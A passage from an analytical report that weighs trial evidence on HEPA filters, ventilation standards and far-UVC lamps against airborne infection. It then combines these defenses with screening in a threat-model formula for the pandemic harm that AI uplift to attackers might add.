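The Milan result is the most positive, and it came from adding only about one air change per hour. However, the purifiers may have worked by reducing pollution rather than infection. Absences fell mainly in fall and spring, not in winter, when respiratory viruses are most common. The effect also disappeared on the most polluted days, when even filtered rooms had unhealthy air. Bonan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate pollution from winter illness. If pollution is the explanation, the 17% effect is weak evidence of what purifiers would do in a pandemic.

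The Nebraska study's abstract reports fewer illness absences in fall and spring, but the fall differences were not statistically significant in any version of the analysis. The Swiss study recorded 13 absences for respiratory infection with air cleaners and 22 without, but it involved only 38 students. Their saliva tested positive for viruses about equally often with and without the cleaners.

The care home trial is the strongest test of the effect on infection itself, and it found no difference. It was designed to detect a halving of infections, and its interval runs from 36% fewer infections to 33% more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Hay and colleagues point out that a 25% reduction could still be worth paying for. They also cite two earlier systematic reviews, which concluded that portable HEPA filters do not reduce respiratory infections in private homes and offices.

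The main result of the Bradford trial, the one British campaigners mention most hopefully, remains unpublished. The researchers assigned 30 primary schools to HEPA filters, ultraviolet devices or neither, but left out the ultraviolet group after finding no adequate guidance on using such devices in schools. ISRCTN's *Classroom air cleaning technology study* (2022), the trial's registration, lists absences for COVID-19 as the primary outcome. The widely repeated figure is "over 20%" fewer illness absences. The Face Mask Store's *HEPA Filters Cut School Illness Absences by 20%* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells protective equipment, traces it to conference talks and evidence to Britain's COVID-19 inquiry. The post gives no confidence interval, and with about ten schools in each group, a difference of that size could easily be chance. The UK education department declined to issue guidance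 until the results were out, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Education*, and a threat model should also wait for them before using the figure.

Evidence on ventilation is more favorable but comes from weaker study designs. Erriu, Hasselgard-Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, reviewed 62 studies and found that schools with mechanical ventilation tended to have fewer infections or absences. Opening windows gave variable results. Many such studies compare schools that differ in other ways, and their measurements can mislead. In Nebraska, for example, Lau and colleagues found that absences were higher when estimated ventilation was higher. They estimated ventilation per person from carbon dioxide, which people exhale. When children stay home sick, carbon dioxide falls and the estimate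 rises, so absences may have raised the ventilation estimate, rather than ventilation causing absences.

Other reviews mostly show that there is little good evidence. *Non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19* screened 13,971 articles on environmental controls and found 19 that met its criteria, including 12 on ventilation and 4 on air cleaning. *Interventions used to reduce infectious aerosol concentrations in hospitals* covers 18 studies. HEPA filters lowered aerosol concentrations in the studies that used them, but only some of the 18 studies found improvements in health.

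The trials are compatible with either a modest reduction in ordinary respiratory infections or no reduction. They don't show that clean air would fail in a pandemic, because children with a filter in their classroom still shared canteens, buses and homes with children who had none, and no trial has cleaned most of the air that a community breathes. An analyst who credits filters with preventing half of infections is relying on the Wells-Riley model, and should label the estimate as a model result.

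### Standards and the buildings that meet them

Building standards are hard to compare because they express clean air in different units. Standard 62.1 from ASHRAE, the American engineering society for heating and ventilation, covers ordinary ventilation and requires 6.7 liters of outdoor air per second for each person in a typical classroom. ASHRAE's Standard 241, from 2023, covers infection control and requires 20 liters of clean air per second for each person in a classroom and 15 in an office. Filtered or disinfected air counts toward that total. Also in 2023, CDC began advising building managers to aim for at least five air changes of clean air per hour.

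The table converts each figure for a hypothetical 200-cubic-meter classroom with 25 people. The last column is calculated as if nothing else removes pathogens from the air.

| Benchmark | Clean air | eACH in the notional classroom | Dose compared with the Nebraska average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nebraska average, as measured by Lau and colleagues | 5.5 L/s of outdoor air per person | 2.5 | – |
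| Patel and colleagues, for vital workplaces | 2.5 eACH, plus respirators | 2.5 | Same, before counting respirators |
| ASHRAE 62.1 | 6.7 L/s of outdoor air per person | 3.0 | 17% lower |
| CDC target | At least 5 air changes per hour | 5 | 50% lower |
| ASHRAE 241 | 20 L/s of clean air per person | 9 | 72% lower |

Standard 241 applies only while a building is in "infection risk management mode," which somebody has to switch on. A building that meets the standard may supply much less clean air on an ordinary day, so its extra protection depends on a warning, much as a response to surveillance does.

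Many classrooms fall short even of the older standard. Lau and colleagues estimated ventilation in 304 Nebraska classrooms and found that 68% were more than 10% below the design rate under Standard 62.1, 16% were close to it and 15% were above it. An earlier survey by their university found nearly 70% of 220 Midwestern classrooms below the standard. These figures can't show how many rooms meet Standard 241, since they leave out any air that central filters clean. They also come from schools in one region, so they are a poor guide to offices, shops or factories.

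Portable filters have not spread far enough to make up the difference. The Face Mask Store reports that the British government had delivered 8,026 air cleaning units by June 2022, about one for every three schools in England. Among local governments, Hertfordshire put filters in every classroom of 63 primary schools, according to SEI, an environmental research institute, and London is equipping 200 schools. Together those schools are about 1% of England's total.

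### Why RAND's 2.5 eACH is not a general target

Patel and colleagues recommend 2.5 eACH for all vital workplaces, meaning those that keep essential services running. Although their scenario is a severe pandemic, they recommend only half of CDC's target because they assume every vital worker also wears a tight-fitting respirator that filters both inhaled and exhaled air.

Their version of the Wells-Riley model requires respirators and clean air together to provide a protection of 100,000 per hour in high-risk workplaces:

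inward protection × outward protection × eACH ≥ 100,000

Without respirators, ventilation and filtration would have to supply 100,000 equivalent air changes per hour (eACH), which no building could do. The estimate assumes that a respirator cuts what its wearer inhales by a factor of 200 and what an infected wearer emits by another factor of 200. Together these reduce the requirement by a factor of 40,000, to 2.5 eACH. If each factor were 100 instead, the requirement would be 10 eACH. Because the 2.5 figure depends on respirators, it can't serve as a standard for schools or shops where people go unmasked.

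The requirement also allows up to a 63% chance of infection under the standard Wells-Riley formula, because it only limits the average dose over the whole outbreak to one infectious dose. Patel and colleagues chose high-risk settings, so most workers would face a lower risk. But lowering the risk in those settings to 10% would take about 24 eACH with the same respirators.

In another respect the plan is cautious, because it sizes the air cleaners to supply all 2.5 eACH, as if the workplaces had no ventilation. Sixteen million workers with 300 cubic meters of space each would need 12 billion cubic meters of clean air an hour, which would take about 10 million portable units. Patel and colleagues put the cost at $500 million to $1 billion, depending on how quickly the government buys them, and know of no evidence that the country has enough. Stored units would not reduce infections until somebody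 delivered them and switched them on, so a threat model should not count them as a passive defense.

### How estimates go wrong

Analysts often use the airflow a system was designed to deliver, which can be much higher than what it delivers in use. For the care home trial, Hay and colleagues cite a manufacturer's test in which a unit removed more than 99% of virus particles from a room-sized chamber in 20 minutes, equivalent to about 14 eACH. In the trial, bedroom units ran on their quietest setting and delivered 60 cubic meters an hour, or 2 eACH in a notional bedroom of 30 cubic meters. The researchers chose low settings because residents would not have tolerated the noise and cold drafts of higher ones. In Milan, the purifiers ran at 60% of capacity, also to limit noise.

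Filtration units may not stay on the setting chosen for them. Rees, Brierley and colleagues (2026) interviewed care home staff for *Lessons learned from using high efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filtration units*, and one worker said night cleaners accidentally switched the units to sleep mode when wiping the touchscreens. Staff wanted a way to lock the settings. Carbon dioxide monitors, which many schools have, would not reveal the problem, because filters don't remove carbon dioxide. An inspector has to check the units or measure particles while people are in the room.

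How much clean air a room already gets also matters, because each additional air change helps less than the one before. Adding 2.5 eACH to a room that has 2 cuts the dose by 56%, but adding it to a room that has 10 cuts it by only 20%. The classrooms in *Classroom air quality in a randomized crossover trial*, a Los Angeles study, already had fairly fine filters in their central systems, so assuming that a portable unit helps as much there as in a room with little clean air would overstate its benefit.

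Another mistake is to count treated rooms without asking where people infect each other. Nearly all the care home residents had single bedrooms. A filter in a room where one person sleeps alone can do little, since a visitor or staff member who comes close usually brings the infection. A filter in a crowded dining room could prevent more, yet both count as one treated room. Coverage should therefore mean the share of infections that would happen in treated rooms, which may differ greatly from the share of rooms or floor area.

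A rough estimate of the share of infections that cleaner air prevents directly is:

B = W × M × E

W is the share of infections that would occur in treated rooms, M is the share of those that spread through shared air, and E is the reduction in risk from the clearance the equipment actually delivers. In the notional case, filters that added 2.5 eACH cut the risk by 43%. If they deliver only half of that, total clearance rises to 3.25 eACH and E falls to 27%. If W is 30% and M is 70%, B is then about 6%. Preventing those infections also prevents some that would have followed, so the effect on a whole epidemic could be larger. But using the 43% directly would overstate the immediate effect about sevenfold.

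## Estimating what far-UVC light prevents

The formula B = W × M × E, which estimates the share of infections that filters prevent, also works for far-UVC. Lamps can clear pathogens from a room so quickly that E, the reduction in risk from shared air, may be far larger than it is for portable filters. The benefit to a population then depends mostly on W, the share of infections that would happen in rooms with lamps, and there is little sign that many rooms have them. Trials have not yet confirmed that people in rooms with lamps get sick less often.

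### How far-UVC differs from older germicidal light

Conventional germicidal lamps emit ultraviolet light at 254 nanometers, which damages a microbe's DNA or RNA so that it can't reproduce. Most far-UVC lamps use krypton chloride and emit mainly at 222 nanometers. *222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that a virus's proteins absorb most of this light and pass the energy on to its genetic material.

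Far-UVC can penetrate something as small as a virus, but the outermost layers of skin and eyes absorb most of it. According to the review *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, far-UVC has little ability to cause the kind of damage that usually precedes skin cancer. The lamps still need filters because they also emit a little light at longer, more harmful wavelengths.

Engineers confine 254-nanometer light, which is more harmful to people than far-UVC, to closed units, empty rooms or the space above people's heads. In an upper-room system, air has to rise into the beam and come back down before anyone benefits. These systems have the longest record of preventing infections. *Far-UVC (222 nm) efficiently inactivates an airborne pathogen in a room-sized chamber* (Eadie, Hiwar and colleagues, 2022) describes a 1942 study in which measles and mumps spread less in classrooms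 that had upper-room lamps. In a later experiment that exposed guinea pigs to tuberculosis patients, 35% caught the disease without the lamps and 9.5% with them. Germicidal light can therefore prevent airborne infection, though these results don't show how much far-UVC would prevent in an office or a school.

Far-UVC shines through the whole room, including the air at face height, so it may depend less on air mixing. It might also help when two people talk face to face, where ventilation does little, but laboratory measurements suggest that this benefit would be small. At a typical intensity of 1 microwatt per square centimeter (µW/cm²), inactivating 90% of airborne influenza virus takes nearly two minutes, but breath travels from one person to another in seconds.

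### From bench tests to occupied rooms

In bench tests, researchers blow airborne virus past a lamp and measure how much light it takes to inactivate it. Buonanno and colleagues found that 90% inactivation took 0.11 millijoules per square centimeter (mJ/cm²) for an influenza virus, 0.19 for a human coronavirus and 0.98 for a mouse norovirus. An engineer can convert such results into eACH:

eACH = 3.6 × E<sub>avg</sub> × k

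E<sub>avg</sub> is the average light intensity in the room in µW/cm², and k is the pathogen's sensitivity in cm²/mJ. For influenza, k is about 20, so an average of 1 µW/cm² should provide about 72 eACH. The portable filters in the hypothetical classroom described earlier added 2.5 eACH.

Eadie and colleagues tested far-UVC in a sealed chamber the size of a small bedroom, with three air changes per hour. They continuously released a common bacterium and measured how much survived with five ceiling lamps on. The bacterium is harder to inactivate than influenza or coronaviruses, so the results may understate the effect on those viruses.

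| Lamp setting | Average intensity at 1.7 m | Reduction in live bacteria | eACH (one standard deviation either way) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 2.73 µW/cm² | 98.4% | 184 (128 to 322) |
| Medium | 0.14 µW/cm² | 92.0% | 35 (27 to 46) |
| Low | 0.01 µW/cm² | 28.7% | About 1.2, calculated from the reduction |

The range for the high setting is wide because, when nearly all the bacteria are gone, a small error in the measured reduction changes the eACH a lot. If the true reduction were 99.2% instead of 98.4%, the eACH would double. Eadie and colleagues also warn that real rooms may be larger and have worse air mixing, which could make the reduction significantly smaller.

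The only one of these tests in an occupied room took place in a Columbia University room where staff clean mouse cages. Used bedding there releases large amounts of mouse norovirus, which is harmless to people. Buonanno and colleagues switched four ceiling lamps on and off in alternate weeks for four months, and found 99.8% less infectious virus in the air with the lamps on (95% interval 98.2% to 99.9%). That reduction would equal 14,800 eACH if the air were perfectly mixed, but it was not, so they prefer an estimate of 1,480 or 2,960, depending on how poor the mixing was. For the lower estimate, the interval is 200 to 3,600. The result comes from 20 air samples in one unusual room with 36 air changes an hour.

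Far-UVC worked much better in both rooms than bench tests predict. According to Buonanno and colleagues, the bench tests imply that the chamber's 184 eACH would have required an average intensity of about 42 µW/cm², at least 15 times what the instruments measured. They suggest that tumbling air may expose particles more fully, or that the bench tests underestimate sensitivity to far-UVC, but they have not settled the question. Because of this discrepancy, engineers can't yet reliably predict a new room's eACH from the lamps' output.

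Neither room test used virus that people had exhaled, and the fluid around exhaled virus might protect it. The nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity is giving two teams about $1 million in total to fill this gap by testing far-UVC on aerosols that people produce (UNMC, *Josh Santarpia, PhD, announced as EXHALE award recipient*).

For a threat model, the exact eACH matters less than these disagreements suggest. In the earlier notional room, where a clearance of 2 per hour left a 63% risk of infection, adding 35 eACH lowers the risk to about 5%, and adding 184 lowers it to about 1%. A fivefold error in eACH here changes the estimated risk by only about four percentage points.

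### Trials that counted infections

Researchers have tested whether germicidal light prevents infections in settings that include classrooms, private homes, a hospital ward and an office building. Several recent trials were in long-term care homes, where residents are frail and spend most of their time indoors.

*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of conventional germicidal light in four Australian homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and fitted devices in corridors, lobbies and dining rooms, but not in residents' own rooms. The devices ran in one zone for six weeks while those in the other stayed off, and the zones swapped after a two-week break. Staff and residents knew which devices were on. Over 110 weeks, the researchers counted 248 infections in zones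 with the lights off and 227 in zones with them on. The rate ratio was 0.91 (95% interval 0.77 to 1.09), so the main result was not statistically significant.

The researchers added a second analysis, of the running total of infections, because the trial ran longer than planned. It found 12.2% fewer infections per week with the light on, a significant difference. The two estimates, 9% and 12%, are close in size and differ mainly in how certain they appear. The main analysis deserves more weight because the researchers chose it in advance. Each point in a running total also includes all earlier infections, which can make a trend look more certain than it is, although the researchers adjusted for this. *How ultraviolet light could reduce respiratory infection in aged care* (Shoubridge and Rogers, 2026) nevertheless introduces the trial as showing a significant reduction.

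The first published results for far-UVC in care homes are more dramatic but much weaker as evidence. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) followed 635 residents of 12 Danish homes for six months. One home had lamps in its common rooms, another had them in common rooms and bedrooms, and ten had none. The researchers did not assign homes at random. They counted infections that led to hospital treatment, including respiratory, urinary and bloodstream infections.

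After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only in common rooms had 88% fewer infections than the homes without lamps (ratio 0.12, interval 0.04 to 0.34). The home that also had lamps in bedrooms had 31% fewer (ratio 0.69, interval 0.23 to about 2). The two homes combined had 60% fewer (ratio 0.40, interval 0.15 to 1.1).

Each treated group had only one home, so anything else unusual about that home could have produced the difference. The home with the 88% reduction had younger residents and cleaned its common rooms daily, while most of the others cleaned theirs less often. Many urinary infections come from a person's own bacteria, which a ceiling lamp can't reach. At least one author is affiliated with UV Medico, which makes the lamps. Kristensen and colleagues say the results suggest bias or chance and are preliminary until a randomized trial confirms them.

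A better test of far-UVC is under way in three care homes in Nova Scotia. *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)* (Nix, Meeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomized trial in which some areas get far-UVC lamps and others get identical-looking lamps that emit only visible light. Neither residents nor staff know which lamps are which, and nasal swabs confirm infections. In June 2026, Kristensen and colleagues described the trial as ongoing.

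The study may still be too small. After a year, it had 178 participants and 30 infections. The researchers calculated they would need between 470 and 968 people to detect a 30% reduction, even before allowing for infections clustering among people who live together. They added a third home and another year, and hoped to reach about 500 people.

*Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) sets out the plan for another trial of upper-room light, a randomized crossover trial in French nursing homes. DecenTrialz lists the trial as recruiting in *Efficacy of Ultraviolet Germicidal Irradiation Devices to Reduce Respiratory Infections*.

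| Trial | Light | Design | Size | Infection rate ratio (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shoubridge and colleagues | Conventional, common areas | Randomized crossover, not blinded | 4 homes, 8 zones | 0.91 (0.77 to 1.09) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC, common rooms | Not randomized | 1 home with 76 residents, against 10 homes with 470 | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.34) |
| Kristensen and colleagues | Far-UVC, common rooms and bedrooms | Not randomized | 1 home with 89 residents, against the same 10 | 0.69 (0.23 to 2.07) |
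| Nix and colleagues | Far-UVC, common areas | Randomized, double-blind | 3 homes, about 500 residents planned | Ongoing in June 2026 |
| Cornille and colleagues | Upper-room | Randomized crossover | French nursing homes | Recruiting |

### How much low coverage explains

Supporters of germicidal light can argue that trials in common areas were bound to find small effects because residents spend most of the day elsewhere. In the Nova Scotia homes, residents spend about three to four hours a day in the areas with lamps. If they are awake for 16 hours and equally likely to catch an infection in each hour, 19% to 25% of infections would start in those areas, so even a perfect lamp could directly prevent no more than about a quarter of infections.

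If Australian residents had similar habits, even a perfect device could have produced a result within that trial's interval, which runs from 23% fewer infections to 9% more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 50% reduction. Its null result therefore doesn't show that germicidal light fails in the rooms where it operates. The Nova Scotia trial has the same problem, because its sample-size calculation used a 30% reduction, which is more than a perfect lamp would directly achieve under these assumptions.

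Low coverage is a weaker explanation for the Australian trial's result if residents mostly infect one another in dining rooms and lounges. If half of all infections started in common areas, perfect devices would have halved infections in the trial, but the interval rules out a reduction that large. Either fewer than half of infections started there or the devices cleaned the air less well than expected. Shoubridge and colleagues had planned to test air samples for viruses, which might have helped settle the question, but pandemic restrictions prevented them from collecting the samples.

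Coverage cannot explain the Danish results either. Lamps in common rooms could prevent 88% of infections only if nearly all infections started in those rooms or followed from ones that did. Adding lamps to bedrooms should have prevented more infections, but the home that had them did worse. Using 88% as the effect of far-UVC would mean relying on a single home.

### The safety evidence and the dispute over it

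Exposure limits restrict how bright lamps can be. The American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which publishes widely used workplace limits, used to allow 23 mJ/cm² of 222-nanometer light over eight hours. In 2022 it raised the limit to about 480 mJ/cm² for skin and 160 mJ/cm² for eyes. Eight hours of constant exposure reaches the old limit at 0.8 µW/cm² and the new eye limit at 5.6 µW/cm². Eadie and colleagues note that the international guideline from ICNIRP, a body that sets radiation limits, was still 23 mJ/cm² when they wrote.

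The chamber's 184 eACH was achieved within the skin limit but not clearly within the eye limit, though Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC*, by a Blueprint Biosecurity employee, presents it as achieved within safe limits. The highest reading at head height, directly under a lamp, was 415 mJ/cm² over eight hours, well above the eye limit. A person standing there might still stay within that limit, because people move around and the brow shades the eyes from overhead light, but a patient lying in bed and looking up would be less protected from the light. At the medium setting, which was close to the stricter ICNIRP guideline, the lamps still provided 35 eACH. If that holds in ordinary rooms, cautious limits would reduce protection only slightly.

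The main case for safety comes from David Brenner, a Columbia University researcher who worked on both room studies. In *Far-UVC Light* (2025), his slides for an expert panel of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), he cites experiments on human skin and corneas, and a study that exposed hairless mice to far-UVC for eight hours a day, five days a week, for 66 weeks. People in a simulated office in Scotland reported no short-term eye discomfort, and a study in a Japanese examination room found no long-term harm to eyes. Brenner concludes that there is extensive evidence of safety within current limits.

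Skeptics can point to gaps in the safety research more than to evidence of harm. Sixty-six weeks of exposure is long for a mouse, but office workers could spend decades under these lamps. Longview Philanthropy, a funder of far-UVC research, says there is much less evidence on eyes than on skin, and mentions anecdotal reports of discomfort above certain levels. It is funding research on photokeratitis, a painful but temporary injury to the cornea. The care home trials have so far added little evidence on safety. Kristensen and colleagues discarded their questionnaires on harms because the data were poor. The Australian trial reported no adverse events, but it used conventional ultraviolet light. The Nova Scotia trial will record skin redness and photokeratitis.

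The other safety dispute concerns indoor air. Far-UVC produces ozone, which irritates the lungs and reacts with other chemicals in the air to form fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues studied both pollutants in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, 2025). Brenner, a co-author, cites the study to argue that air quality changes significantly only when lamps exceed exposure limits in very airtight rooms.

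Other ozone measurements are inconclusive. Buonanno and colleagues found no effect on ozone, but they hadn't expected one with 36 air changes an hour. Early readings in the Danish trial were below the instrument's detection limit, and the researchers plan to publish a fuller study. Ozone builds up most in badly ventilated rooms, where extra disinfection would also do the most good. Some of those rooms may need better ventilation before anyone installs lamps, which would raise the cost.

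### What exists in 2026

Reliable public figures are hard to find for how many far-UVC lamps are installed, how many buildings have them, what it costs to equip a room, and how many lamps factories could make in a year. The forum essay *If far-UV is so great, why isn't it everywhere?* describes a market with very few suppliers, most of which required buyers to have a consultation and often to use the supplier's own installers. A December 2025 update welcomed a new product that people could simply buy. Businesses also want a cost–benefit analysis, which nobody can do well without better evidence on infections.

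The Danish trial gives a rough idea of how many lamps a building needs. Its common rooms had about one lamp for every 13 to 25 square meters. The home with lamps only in common rooms had 30 lamps for 76 residents, and the home that also had them in bedrooms had 96 for 89 residents. At the lower rate, equipping the common rooms of homes with a million residents would take about 400,000 lamps. Adding offices, schools and shops would take many more.

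US regulation has no obvious category yet for lamps that shine on people. FDA regulates germicidal lamps as medical devices when their makers intend a medical use. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *FDA Classifies Whole-Room Microbial-Reduction Devices as Class II for Enhanced Regulation*, FDA's category for whole-room devices requires safeguards that stop them from running while anyone is in the room. This seems to exclude the main use of far-UVC. A separate category for air purifiers typically covers enclosed units. FDA's *24 Hour Summary* (2025) records that the panel wanted a clearer boundary between the responsibilities of FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency.

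FDA (2025) wrote in its briefing for the panel that no generally accepted method existed for testing how well ultraviolet devices disinfect, so regulators often rely on studies that manufacturers design. The agency had also not seen enough evidence that automated ultraviolet devices reduce infections that patients catch in hospital. The panel wanted a clear distinction between lowering the amount of pathogen in a room and preventing infections.

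Most current programs are still gathering evidence. Blueprint Biosecurity has announced Airborne Infection Resilience, a multi-year effort to coordinate trial planning, safety studies and deployment guidance (MTEC, *Blueprint Biosecurity*). In January 2026, another Blueprint program was seeking plans for studies of whether far-UVC reduces infections, and Nnadi was preparing an application (*Request for feedback on FIR EOI (Far-UVC protocol)*, 2026). A trial in Bolivia compares real and sham far-UVC lamps at hospital sinks, but it measures contamination rather than infections (PreMiEr, *International Trial to Test Far-UVC Light as a Hospital Disinfection Tool*, 2026).

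US public money is going to indoor air more broadly. ARPA-H's *BREATHE research teams kick off efforts to enhance indoor air quality* announces federal funding for systems that monitor a building's air and respond with extra ventilation or disinfection. This funding could help far-UVC, but an analyst shouldn't count it as spending on lamps. Even upper-room UV light, which is decades older than far-UVC, is only now reaching some hospital pilots. In October, CHAIR (2026), a Canadian coalition against hospital infections, announced letters of intent to test it in Winnipeg and British Columbia.

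*Are far-UVC interventions overhyped?*, a report by the donor-advising charity Founders Pledge, recommends that funders support germicidal light of any wavelength rather than commit to far-UVC specifically, because safety, cost and real-world effectiveness remain uncertain. Threat models could likewise count upper-room systems that already work instead of waiting for far-UVC.

### From one room to a population

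An analyst has to calculate the effect of far-UVC separately for rooms with and without lamps, then combine the results. Averaging a chamber result over many rooms first can greatly overstate the benefit. Suppose 1% of a country's rooms get lamps that add 184 eACH, and every room starts with a clearance of 2. The average room gains 1.84 eACH, so the formula for dose implies that people inhale 48% less pathogen. In fact, people in the rooms with lamps inhale about 99% less, and everyone else inhales as much as before. If exposure was equal in all rooms, the total falls by only about 1%.

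Lamps also have to keep working. A few lamps in the Danish study were found unplugged, and FDA's panel pointed out that lamps lose output as they age. An installed lamp should count toward coverage only if somebody checks that it still works.

Counting lamps that nobody has made yet can cause an even larger error. Suppose a government plans to buy 10 million lamps, enough to cover rooms where 30% of infections would happen. If 70% of those infections spread through shared air and the lamps prevent 90% of that spread, the finished program would directly prevent about 19% of all infections. But if factories can supply only 500,000 lamps a year, and the first ones go to typical rooms, the program would prevent about 2% after two years. Without a count of working lamps, an analyst has little basis for assuming that far-UVC has more than a negligible effect in 2026.

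## Combining the defenses in one estimate

A threat model has to account for all four defenses at once, and they enter it in two places. Screening lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Surveillance, ventilation and far-UVC lower the harm from an attack that does succeed. The harm a model adds, which would be N × Δp × H without defenses, becomes:

N × Δp × (1 − s) × (1 − d) × H

Here s is the share of otherwise successful attempts that screening stops, and d is the share of deaths that the other three defenses together prevent after an outbreak begins. Both measure only changes since the baseline date.

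### Working through the formula

The earlier notional case assumed 10 attempts a year, 100,000 deaths per success, and a new model that raises the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.4%. Without defenses, the model adds 3,000 expected deaths a year. If s is 0.5 and d is 0.4, the addition falls to 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of that number, which is 900 deaths. If a later model triples Δp from 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points, the addition rises to 2,700 deaths, or 90% of the original. If Δp grew to about 3.3 times its original value, the increase would cancel the effect of the defenses completely.

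Nobody knows how fast Δp will grow, but Kaelber expects that the teams and resources needed to engineer a virus will continue to shrink as AI design tools improve. Kaelber also argues that near-term threats from AI will resemble natural pandemics and older biological weapons. If so, evidence on how well clean air and surveillance work against known viruses is a reasonable guide to d for now.

The formula applies to one kind of attacker and one broad scenario at a time. Anterola and colleagues likewise fix the attacker, the target and the route before they estimate a baseline, add the AI uplift and total the risk. Using one average s for all attackers can be misleading. Suppose novices make 90% of attempts and organized groups 10%, but each accounts for half of the harm a model adds. If screening stops 55% of the novices' attempts and 5% of the groups', it stops half of all attempts but only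 30% of the added harm.

Expert forecasts offer only a loose check on the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median forecast of yearly risk was about two-thirds lower with a package of model safeguards and mandatory screening. That is close to the 70% cut in the notional case, but the forecast is of total risk and the package is a different mix of measures. The experts also expected the package to bring risk close to baseline whether AI had enabled 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a live virus. If the package removed a fixed share of the added risk, more would remain in the 50% case. The experts may have assumed that model safeguards block much of the AI's help, which would lower Δp itself.

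### Why partial coverage of air can disappoint

The share of deaths that clean air prevents depends on how easily the pathogen spreads. Epidemiologists describe spread with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. (It is unrelated to the R that stood for expected harm in the baseline formula.) R0 is its value at the start of an outbreak, when nobody is immune or taking precautions. With clean air in some places:

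R = R0 × (1 − coverage × efficacy)

Coverage is the share of transmission that would happen in treated places, and efficacy is the share of that transmission that the equipment prevents. If R0 is 3, coverage is 30% and efficacy is 80%, R is 3 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.8), or 2.28. Each infected person still infects more than two others on average, so the outbreak keeps growing, but more slowly.

A standard equation converts R into z, the share of people who eventually catch the pathogen if they mix at random and nobody else intervenes:

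z = 1 − exp(−R × z)

The table applies it to the same 30% coverage and 80% efficacy for pathogens that spread at different rates.

| R0 | R with partial coverage | Infected without clean air | Infected with it | Infections prevented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 0.99 | 42% | Very few | Nearly all |
| 1.5 | 1.14 | 58% | 24% | 60% |
| 2 | 1.52 | 80% | 60% | 25% |
| 3 | 2.28 | 94% | 86% | 9% |
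| 6 | 4.56 | 99.7% | 98.9% | 1% |

The correct d for the same equipment could therefore be nearly 1 or nearly 0. An analyst who took d from a study of seasonal influenza, which spreads relatively slowly, would greatly overstate the protection against a more contagious pathogen.

The results change so much because an outbreak can't sustain itself once R falls below 1. For a pathogen with an R0 of 3, raising coverage from zero to 30% spares about 8% of the population from infection. Raising it from 50% to 80% spares about 59%, because R falls from 1.8 to 1.08. Bringing R down to 1 would take coverage of about 83%, so a program that stops at 30% may look like a failure even though it has reached more than a third of the coverage needed.

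In an early estimate, since superseded, 1Day Sooner and Rethink Priorities' *Air safety to combat global catastrophic biorisks* (2023) found that mass deployment could cut transmission of a measles-like pathogen by 68%, which it described as about a third of the effort needed to prevent a pandemic. With a notional R0 of 15, a 68% cut would leave R at 4.8. The same analysis estimated that upgrading all US commercial buildings would cost roughly $214 billion, and cautioned that nobody could precisely estimate the effect on a whole population.

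Slower growth still helps. If each infection leads to the next after five days, cutting R from 3 to 2.28 lengthens the doubling time of infections from about 3.2 days to 4.2. A thousandfold increase then takes about 42 days instead of 32, which leaves ten more days to distribute respirators or start making a vaccine. The equation for z leaves out this benefit because it assumes nobody uses the extra time.

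### Defenses that help, duplicate or depend on each other

Multiplying (1 − s) by (1 − d) is reasonable when screening and the other defenses act independently. Within d, surveillance, ventilation and far-UVC interact too much for an analyst to estimate the fraction of deaths each would prevent alone and then multiply the remaining fractions together.

Two defenses together sometimes prevent more infections than their separate results suggest. Suppose R0 is 3, clean air cuts transmission by 24%, and an early public response cuts it by 60%. Clean air alone lowers R to 2.28 and prevents 9% of infections. The response alone lowers R to 1.2 and prevents 67%. Together they lower R to 0.91, and the outbreak dies out. Multiplying the shares of infections that remain under each defense (91% and 33%) would wrongly predict that 30% of infections still occur. The analyst should therefore combine the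 effects on transmission first, then calculate infections and deaths once.

Defenses sometimes duplicate each other. A government that closes schools gets no benefit from the lamps inside them, so the 24% and the 60% may overlap. Filters and lamps in the same room also overlap, because their clearance rates add, as in the equation that Patel and colleagues use for air cleaning. In a room with a clearance of 2 per hour, filters that add 2.5 leave 44% of the dose, and lamps that add 35 leave 5.4%. Using both raises total clearance to 39.5, which leaves 5.1% of the dose, rather than the 2.4% that multiplying the two figures would give. The filters add almost nothing to the lamps and would do more good in a room without lamps.

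Some defenses work only together, such as an early alarm and a stockpile of air cleaners. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early alarm and a timely response, and an independent 50% chance that the stockpile is large enough. The chance of both is only 10%. An analyst who treated the alarm and the stockpile as separate layers, either of which could succeed alone, would estimate a 60% chance of success.

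### When defenses fail together

Experts convened by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) favored layered defenses across AI and biology. One layer may work where another fails, but multiplying their failure rates assumes that the layers fail independently. That assumption can be wrong even for simple equipment like air filters. Patel and colleagues cite 1970s research at Los Alamos National Laboratory which suggested that a second filter adds less protection than ventilation engineers often assume. Under the engineers' assumption, if one particle in 10,000 gets through one filter, one in 100 million gets through two in a row.

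Public programs have more obvious reasons to fail together. One budget cut or change of government could weaken the enforcement of screening, the sequencing of wastewater and the maintenance of air cleaners in the same year. Suppose there are two equally likely futures:

| Future | s | d | Added harm that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programs funded | 0.8 | 0.7 | 6% |
| Programs lapsed | 0.2 | 0.1 | 72% |
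| Average of the two futures | 0.5 | 0.4 | 39% |

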